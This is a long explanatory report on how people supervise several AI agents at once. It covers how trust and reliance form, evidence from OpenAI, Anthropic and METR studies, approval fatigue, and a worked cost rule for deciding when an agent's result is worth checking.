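# Delegating several tasks at once to AI agents: how trust forms and when to check the work

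## From one supervised chat to many delegated tasks

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with a language model choosing each step. People can now give an agent work that would take them hours, and run several agents at once. The supervisor, the person who delegates the tasks and answers for the results, has to decide how far to rely on work that no one watched. Most of the evidence about that decision comes from software development, where agents caught on first, but some is decades older and concerns autopilots and industrial robots.

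Suppose a product manager at a small firm sets up four agents at nine. The first has to find out why some customers cannot reset their passwords and fix the problem. The second updates the quarterly sales forecast, the third lists which of sixty supplier contracts renew before March, and the fourth drafts a help page. She spends twenty minutes writing the instructions, then goes to a meeting. When she checks at ten, the password agent has stopped because it needs her approval for a command that changes the customer database. She reads the command and approves it without fully understanding it. The contracts agent has sent a question about whether a rolling monthly agreement counts as a renewal. By half past eleven, half an hour before lunch, all four have finished, and she has a changed program, a spreadsheet, a list, a page of text and four short summaries.

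Each of those four runs, from instruction to result, is called a session. The request about the database was a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the supervisor allows or refuses a specific action. Most agent tools also offer auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each action, and people use it more as they gain experience. When the agent asked about monthly agreements, it needed a fact that only the manager could supply, rather than permission.

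In an ordinary chat the reply is the product. The person reads it because there is nothing else to do with it, so a wrong answer at least has to get past a reader. In a session the product is a changed file or database, and what appears on the screen is the agent's own summary of what it did. If the sales forecast rests on last year's prices, the summary may well leave that out. The line between the two ways of working is blurred, of course. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed usage data from OpenAI and found that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of turns in the chatbot ChatGPT used at least one outside tool, against 60.3% in Codex, the company's agent product. (A turn is one request together with the work that follows it.)

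Delegation also changes what people do while the agent works. In *Don't Wait for Claude*, a developer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calculated that someone who sits through a seven-minute wait each time gets through four cycles of work in an hour. Starting another task fills the wait, but the developer found that returning to the first one was the hard part, because it meant remembering what to check as well as what the request had been. Claude Code's creator, who runs five sessions at a time, keeps track of them with numbered tabs and system notifications.

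### How much work people hand over

Codex runs each task in its own thread, so a user can start a second task without waiting for the first to finish. Its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but Johnston and colleagues found that only a minority of users worked with agents. Among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with company accounts.

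Running agents at the same time was even rarer. The researchers counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped, in different threads, for at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of Codex users on company accounts and 63.9% on personal accounts never ran two at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own employees, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for two and a half hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and know the models well, so their habits may show where other workplaces are heading but are little evidence of how those workplaces use agents now.

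The size of each task has grown as well. In a sample of personal accounts, the share of users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An automated classifier estimated these durations from the text of the requests, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, so the trend deserves more weight than the levels. The first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request over an hour of human work. This matters for supervision because people tend to hand over the largest piece at the start, before they have seen any of the agent's work on it.

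The other large body of figures comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. Six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week. Since a week has 168 hours, each employee had, on average, more than one agent working around the clock. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that the ratio was nineteen to one in the research organisation, and that the count includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its own task.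 Since one session may start several subagents, the ratio overstates how many separate tasks each person had to keep in mind.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Meanwhile, the share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives examples of this "meta-work", including writing specifications for runs with many agents, setting one agent to review another's output, building an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and giving agents performance reviews. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time,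 but the figure doesn't support that. It comes from an automated classifier that judged 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, and a chat about managing agents may take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon.

Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, accepts this but points out that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. His objection is stronger than it may look, because an agent's waiting matters only if somebody needed the result sooner. A person who starts six sessions before lunch and collects the results at four will produce a lot of waiting but perhaps no loss. A firm that tried to reduce the 80% would also be pressing its staff to answer faster, and the quickest way to answer a permission prompt is to approve it without reading it.

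The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence that attention is short. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take to read the text that agents produced in a week, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that it would take 12 hours for someone in marketing and communications, 26 for someone in legal and policy work, and 43 for someone in finance, which is already more than a working week. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours. Nobody needs to read every line an agent writes, so these figures are an upper limit on the reading required. But they show that most of these people can no longer read everything, the habit that kept chat users safe. The agents also give little help in choosing what to read first. One engineer compared them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened with the same urgency as another who is bleeding.

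Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that they found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. This is some reassurance that the work did not get worse as people saw less of it, but people delete code when they notice something wrong with it, so code with an unnoticed fault counts as good work on this measure. In this report, a fault is an error in a result or action that would matter if it went unnoticed. Anthropic has not published the raw data, and Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives of the company, which was then preparing to list its shares.

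### Outside software

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reported that knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. This growth started from a small base. At companies where they could see employees' job titles, Johnston and colleagues measured how much of each person's AI output came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. The share was 26.8% for the average engineer and 1.9% for the average person in a legal role. Inside OpenAI, legal, finance and recruiting staff switched late but quickly, and had moved most of their use to Codex by around April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

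The tasks such people delegate vary widely. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's business school, told Axios (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026) that he had asked Claude Code to update his five-year-old paper on universal voting by mail, a kind of work academics consider worthwhile but don't do. Hall can tell whether the update is sound because he wrote the original paper, but many other users don't know enough about the tasks they delegate to judge the results.

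For Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies, publishers and manufacturers. It adds that the researchers chose them for variety and do not claim they are representative. The interviews can therefore show that something happens in ordinary firms, but not how often.

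Several of the cases retold in Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) involve people who could not have done the work themselves. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program that monitors filtration rates and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. The inspector cannot check the code by reading it, but someone who knows the plant can compare the program's readings with the filters, which may be a better check. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Outdated assumptions don't change how a forecast looks, so only someone who knew the current ones and thought to check would catch the error.

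Some heavy users in the interviews also left the checking to colleagues by passing long AI output straight on to them. In one case this was a seven-page set of instructions for the IT team. People had begun to call these messages "Claude grenades", because they take seconds to send but the recipient needs perhaps a quarter of an hour to work out what they mean. The person who delegated the task no longer answers for the result, and the recipient becomes the supervisor without having agreed to it. By contrast, law firms in the study had junior and senior lawyers go over AI drafts together so that the juniors would learn to judge them.

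Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people handed over consequential tasks, contrary to the older assumption that they would keep such tasks for themselves.

### Trust and reliance

The product manager has to decide whether to rely on her forecast and send it to the board before lunch. Automation researchers learned early to distinguish reliance from trust. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Put simply for AI agents, trust is the supervisor's belief that an agent will do a task well. Reliance is acting on that belief, such as by using a result or letting an action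 go ahead without checking it.

Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, and the morning described above shows why. The manager approved a database command she didn't understand, perhaps because she had to get back to a meeting rather than because she particularly trusted the agent. People also check the work of agents they think are excellent, as when a payment is for half a million. Asking people how much they trust their agents is therefore a poor way to estimate how much they check, and finding out what they rely on requires observing what they do.

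Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse, or over-reliance, is relying on automation too much, as when an operator stops watching a system that can fail. Disuse, or under-reliance, is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a typical cause of disuse, because operators who get too many of them switch the alarm off and then get no warning of a real problem. A supervisor's reliance on an agent is calibrated when it matches how dependable the agent is on that kind of task, given how serious a mistake would be.

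Trust in an agent should depend on the kind of task. Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and added two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. An autopilot does a fairly fixed set of things, so a pilot may manage with one overall opinion of it. The product manager's agents all run on the same model, which may be very good at finding renewal dates in contracts but poor at noticing that a price list is out of date. If she had a single level of trust in "the agent", even if correct on average, she would check the list of contracts too closely and the forecast hardly at all.

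One bad result therefore does not prove over-reliance. If an agent gets one help page in fifty wrong and a wrong page means sending an apologetic email, it is reasonable to leave the pages unchecked, even though a wrong one will occasionally go out. A policy that loses more than it saves would count against the manager. To judge a policy, she needs to know how often faults occur, how much harm they do, and the catch rate of each check, meaning the share of faults it finds.

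### The stages of supervision

Checking finished work is only one part of the supervisor's job. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the whole job for earlier machines and called it human supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his scheme in five stages. The supervisor plans, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions it can execute, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when something needs to change, and learns from the episode. Two loops connect the stages. For a small correction, the supervisor goes from intervening back to teaching. After a completed run, the supervisor uses its lessons in the next plan.

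Park and colleagues studied whether this still fits when the machine decides how to do the job. They observed 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, who thought aloud while working with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the work. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings.

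| Sheridan's stage | What the supervisor did | What Park and colleagues found with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set the goal, the constraints and the strategy | **Plan**: the written plan doubles as the agent's first instruction |
| Teach | Translated the plan into commands | **Teach**: only corrections remain, in follow-up prompts |
| Monitor | Watched the run and judged how it was going | **Monitor** (watching), **Wait** (doing something else) and **Review** (judging the finished work) |
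| Intervene | Revised the instructions or took over | A return to **Teach**, or a **Manual Fix** by the developer's own hand |
| Learn | Reflected on the run before planning the next | **Update Assets**: writing the lesson into files that guide agents on later tasks |

The change that matters most for trust is that monitoring has been split up. Sheridan's supervisor judged the work while watching it, but the developers often did not watch, so they had to judge it afterwards, in Review. One planned the next task while an agent ran, and another told the researchers, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." One developer explained that some things only become visible in Review, because a plan cannot hold everything its writer intends and the agent fills the gaps by guessing. Learning has also moved partly from the supervisor's understanding into a file, which helps in the next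 session but may leave the supervisor knowing no more than before.

The researchers explained Sheridan's five stages to the developers before asking them to draw, which may partly explain why some of the developers' stages match his. They did tell the developers that they need not follow his stages, and the evidence for Wait and Review is stronger because those stages depart from what the developers had just heard. People probably also monitor more when they know a researcher is watching their screen than they would alone.

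Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 concerned Review, five times as many as the 73 that concerned Monitor, while 204 concerned Plan and 74 concerned Wait. They chose threads rich in such passages, and people post about what gives them trouble, so the counts measure what developers find worth discussing, not how they spend their time.

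The diagrams follow one task from beginning to end. The product manager had four tasks, each at a different stage, and while she was reading the database command, she could only be in the Wait stage for the other three. Almost everything she would know about those three had to come from the results and the agents' own summaries.

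## How people come to trust work they did not watch

What the product manager does with her forecast will depend on what she already believes about the agent. She had some expectation of it before her first session, perhaps because a colleague had praised it. Some of the results she got back were clearly right and one was clearly wrong, and each changed her expectation a little. The resulting belief determined whether she delegated the next task and how closely she read the result, which gave her new evidence about the agent.

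Only the faults a supervisor notices can lower her trust. Suppose an agent gets ten forecasts in a hundred wrong, and she looks over them quickly and finds three of the ten errors. She will think the agent got 97 right, when it got 90 right. If it makes ten errors again next year, but she reads less closely and finds only one, it will seem to have improved to 99. An agent's track record is therefore only as reliable as the checks behind it, and it will tend to look better to a supervisor who checks less.

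### What people bring to the first task

People have some trust in an AI system before they see any of its results. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a division of trust into three types, credited to Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015). Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, situational trust depends on current circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system.

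People's attitude to automation has a sizeable effect on how accurate they expect an AI to be. Biswas and colleagues used a questionnaire to score 240 people's attitudes from 1 to 5, and later asked how often they expected an AI to be right on tasks they were about to start. Each extra point went with an expected accuracy about 8 percentage points higher. People who knew more about AI also expected more of it.

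Developers also differ in how much freedom they give their agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The activity still made some difference, as 53% of developers gave testing a 4 or 5, while 34% gave planning one of those ratings.

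Developers may still take the task into account, because the remaining 70% of the variation includes whatever each developer does differently from one activity to the next. If one developer supervises agents loosely on tests and closely on documentation, and another does the reverse, their differences cancel out in the average for each activity. The survey does rule out a shared view among developers of which activities are safe to hand over. One would expect such a view if they were all learning from the same agents' successes and failures.

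Trust also depends on the situation, above all on the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% of them described adjusting their trust to the situation. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, and put the figure at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The stakes don't change the chance that an answer is right, so this respondent was sensibly adjusting reliance rather than trust.

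Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) trusted agents more in areas they did not know. One said of an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". People are least able to recognise faults in unfamiliar areas, so an agent's record there will look clean whether or not its work is good. Some participants gave the same prompt to two different agents and took agreement as reassurance, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

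*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 6,819 code changes that agents proposed and projects accepted. Core developers, who know a project well, reviewed changes in more depth and suggested alternative solutions. Occasional contributors tended to accept changes before verification was complete. The analysis covers only behaviour, so the occasional contributors may have trusted the agents more or may not have known what else to check.

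### An experiment with one AI and three tasks

Biswas and colleagues studied what happens to people's beliefs about an AI when they move between different tasks with it. Each of the 240 participants, all adults in the United States, did ten rounds of each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 rounds. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks.

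Before each task, participants rated how likely the AI was to be right, from 0 to 100, and said how confident they were in themselves. They then either answered on their own or let the AI answer. Afterward, they saw the AI's answer next to the correct one and rated the AI again.

Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85% of the time, rather than 55%, would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate 9 to 13 points higher, even though the AI got seven in ten sentences wrong in that task.

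When the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted what people expected of it in the next. The order of the tasks was random, so optimists giving high numbers throughout can't explain this result. The researchers' case for treating all carry-over as irrational is weaker. A person who has seen a system do one thing well has some reason to expect it to do other things well, just as they would with a new colleague. That expectation becomes a problem when the system's abilities are as uneven as they were here.

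Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. The standard of comparison was Bayes' rule, which gives the size of revision that a piece of evidence justifies. The researchers had asked each person in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what if it were wrong. From the replies they worked out how firmly the person held the starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier results, n. After the t-th real result, the belief should then change by

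(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and m is the belief that Bayes' rule had given up to that point. Take someone who starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier results. If the first answer is wrong, the change should be (0 − 0.6) / (9 + 1), or −6 points, which brings the belief down to 54%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, so this person would stop at about 57%. The estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 of the full step under several ways of handling the data. It may still exaggerate how slow people were, because hypothetical questions give a noisy measure of n, and noise of that kind pulls the estimate towards zero.

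Belief in the AI then influenced whether people delegated. When the researchers considered belief and self-confidence together, 10 more points of belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about a fifth, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Belief had the larger effect, but the difference was smaller than Biswas and colleagues imply by emphasising belief as the main driver. The effect of belief was weakest for the picture questions, where most people were already letting the AI answer.

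No one who supervises agents works under the favorable conditions of this experiment. The answers were scripted and short, participants could only accept the AI's answer or do without it, and they saw the correct answer after every round. The product manager may not learn for months that her forecast was wrong. An hour's work is also seldom simply right or wrong, since the formulas in a forecast can be perfect and the prices a year old. The figures of 3 to 4 points and one half are therefore specific to this experiment. The direction of both effects probably carries over, because people who get less feedback have even less to help them correct a belief they formed elsewhere.

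### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest body of evidence on behaviour in real work. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

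The agent often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for test results or other diagnostic information, and in 13% it asked about a vague request. These stops save the supervisor some work, but she also has to trust the agent to recognize when it needs her. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The contracts agent asked the product manager about monthly agreements. An agent that unknowingly builds a forecast on last year's prices has no question to ask, so the supervisor can't tell from its silence that anything is wrong.

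Anthropic interprets the two rising figures as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, trust has grown because the agents proved reliable, and users are still supervising them. Anthropic's internal figures are consistent with this. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

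People may instead get used to the agent and stop checking its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Someone in that state may feel no loss when they turn on auto-approve, because their review had already stopped working as a check.

The rise in interruptions is the best argument that trust is more than habit, but it is weaker than it first appears. People supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough to carry on alone. Interruptions could also rise without people becoming more watchful, because someone who approves each action can object by refusing one, but under auto-approve the only way to object is to interrupt. Experienced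 users may take on harder tasks too, as Anthropic points out, and harder tasks need more input. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they do let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that habit plays a part. They tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard and found no significant link between autonomy and safeguards in any of them, although developers who gave agents more freedom after careful thought might be expected to add safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval of actions without close review in 48 of 77 combinations. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least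 one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and some developers may have had good reason not to look closely at actions that could do little harm.

Part of the rise may come from the default setting and from which users were counted, rather than from trust or habit. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some newcomers were on manual approval only because they had not found the alternative. The auto-approve curve also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user had to run about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published. Users that active are enthusiasts, and most people whom the agent disappointed had stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

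Experienced users supervise differently, but nobody has yet shown that they are better at choosing what to check. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, record the kind of task in each session, and have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the results, including ones nobody had questioned. If users' trust is well placed, their use of auto-approve should grow mainly on tasks where the sample contains few faults, and should fall on a given task after a failure on it. If it is habit, their use of auto-approve should grow with the number of prompts they have seen, whatever the task. A more direct test would plant harmless faults in some sessions and compare how many new and experienced users catch.

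Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most subscribers would now start in a mode that lets Claude work without the usual permission prompts, partly because people approved 97% of them anyway. The February figures predate this change. If newcomers and veterans alike mostly stay with the new setting, the old default probably explains much of the earlier climb from 20% to 40%.

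The two readings can both be true of one person. A developer may have good reason to stop checking after fifty sound results, but then fail to start again when the work changes. This does the least damage in software, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that verifying a result in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Trust may grow more slowly in those fields, and misplaced trust would also take longer to discover.

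### Why a sense of success misleads

People often judge a tool by how the work felt. The best evidence of how far that feeling can be from the facts comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit the use of AI.

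The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers remembered it as taking about 80. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

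The size of the error is striking because these people knew the code thoroughly and had been present throughout the work. But the trial concerned time, and it doesn't prove that people can't recognise a good result. Someone can misjudge how long a task took and still be right about whether the result is sound. The trial does cast doubt on the general feeling that working with AI is going well, and a supervisor who hasn't looked closely relies largely on that feeling.

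The trial's estimate of how AI affects speed is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and agents have improved greatly since. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

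METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent was running. Anyone supervising four sessions at once has the same difficulty, since their time is split among them.

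Developers still had some idea of where AI would help, which is what Lee and See called resolution. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second experiment and estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall, but 12% on the tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. Their predictions are a better guide to which tasks to delegate than to how much the delegation achieved.

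Estimates of the benefit have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

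People may feel that AI saves them a lot of time partly because they use it for low-value tasks they might otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the saving feels large, but the project hardly needs the dashboard, and without AI the researcher might never have built it. This is easy to do when delegating several tasks at once, because the user can always start another session for something that would be nice to have.

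People can also come to trust an agent's work because someone else deals with its problems. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare outcomes as firms adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews then took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so part of the gain never reached the finished software. The person who delegated the task sees code within the hour, but the extra comments and corrections come later and may fall to a colleague, so they have little effect on the delegator's judgment of the agent's work.

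The newest measurement shows that better models help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. But the study compared two models, and testing whether people can tell how much AI helps them requires comparing work with AI to work without it. In May, METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had both asked people to estimate how much AI helped them and measured the actual effect for the same people.

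### After one visible failure

People can also make the opposite error and give up a good system because they saw it fail once. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of the finding, a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and people then rely less even on algorithms that do better than the alternative. Suppose the product manager discovers the old prices in her forecast and goes back to building forecasts by hand. If she makes more mistakes than the agent, she is now worse off, but she is unlikely to keep count of her own mistakes.

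The loss of trust can also spread. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues (2024), in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The manager might start rereading every line of the contracts list because of the forecast error, though one old price list doesn't justify that much caution.

This seems to contradict the experiment with three tasks, where people revised their beliefs too little after both errors and successes. The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns a belief on a scale and the other a choice between using a system and dropping it. A fall of three points may be enough to make someone drop a system if they were already close to doing so. Averages also hide how differently people react. When Ryser and colleagues asked how false answers from ChatGPT had affected their trust,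 49% of users reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant one.

How far belief should fall after a failure depends on how much evidence it rested on. By the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a belief of 90% that rests on the equivalent of twenty earlier results drops to about 86% after one failure. If it rests on only two, it drops to 60%. A large loss of trust in an agent that someone recently started using may therefore be justified.

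The same is true of a long record that nobody checked. Some of the people in the survey by Ryser and colleagues hadn't known that ChatGPT could produce convincing falsehoods until the questionnaire showed them one. One of them wrote, "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." That is a fair inference for someone who had accepted all those answers because they read well. The product manager is in much the same position if she came across the old prices by accident. Before deciding whether to keep relying on the agent, she could open three or four of its earlier forecasts and check which prices they used.

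## Calculating when a result is worth checking

Opening three or four old forecasts would take the product manager about a quarter of an hour. Whether that is worth doing depends on how likely the forecasts are to contain a fault, how likely she is to notice it, and how much harm it would do. The same is true of every result her agents deliver. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that a result contains a fault, d is the catch rate of the check, L is the loss if a fault passes, and c is the cost of checking. It is convenient to measure both L and c in minutes of work.

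The rule comes from comparing the average loss with and without a check. If she uses a result unchecked, she loses L with probability q, which averages q × L. If she checks first, she spends c every time and still loses L when the check misses a fault, which averages c + q × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore saves q × d × L − c on average. Calibrated reliance means checking a result when this saving is positive and otherwise using it as it is.

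Suppose 5% of forecasts contain a fault and a 15-minute check finds 60% of faults. Each check then has a 3% chance of finding a fault, so it is worth doing if a missed fault would waste more than 15 / 0.03 = 500 minutes, a little over a working day. If a 15-minute check found only 15% of faults, the threshold would be 2,000 minutes, or about four working days.

The rule compares one check with no check, but there may be a third option when the stakes are high. The table gives the average total minutes spent on checking and lost to missed faults when 5% of results contain a fault.

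| Loss if a fault passes | No check | 15 minutes, finds 15% | 15 minutes, finds 60% | 60 minutes, finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 32 | 23 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 58 | 35 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 440 | 215 | 110 |

With 400 minutes at stake, she should use the result unchecked. With 1,000 she should make the better of the two quick checks, and with 10,000 she should spend the hour. The extra 45 minutes are worth spending when more than 3,000 are at stake. The weakest check beats no check in the last row, but it leaves most of the expected loss in place. She should not be very reassured when it finds nothing, because the chance of a fault has fallen only from 5% to 4.3%.

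### What the rule assumes

The rule leaves out the time the manager needs to fix a fault once she finds it. If the repair takes r minutes, finding the fault saves only L − r minutes, and the condition becomes q × d × (L − r) > c. A two-hour repair would raise the threshold for L from 500 minutes to 620. The correction matters most when the manager can only fix the fault by redoing the whole job by hand.

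If one sound forecast in ten raises a false alarm that takes her half an hour to rule out, each check takes about three minutes longer on average and the threshold rises to about 595. Averages are also a poor guide when a loss could close the firm, because she would not get a hundred more forecasts to even it out. She should check those forecasts even when the calculation comes out slightly against checking.

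Assuming that all faults are alike does more damage. Suppose 4% of forecasts contain a wrong total, which would lose her 100 minutes, and a quick look finds three quarters of these. Another 1% rest on old prices, which would lose her 5,000 minutes, and the quick look never finds them. Taken together, 5% of forecasts have a fault, the look finds 60% of faults, and the average fault loses her 1,080 minutes. That makes q × d × L about 32 minutes, so a 15-minute check seems justified. But the look finds only wrong totals, which saves an average of 3 minutes per forecast. When a task can go wrong in several ways, she should calculate q × d × L for each and add the results.

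The estimates can be rough. If a wrong forecast would waste a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, the check would still be worth doing even if the true value of q were a quarter of her estimate.

Three task characteristics listed in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) help with the estimates. Verifiability, meaning how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, affects both c and d. Criticality, meaning the severity of a failure, and reversibility both affect L. An error in an email does less harm in a draft, where someone can still correct it, than after the email has gone to a customer.

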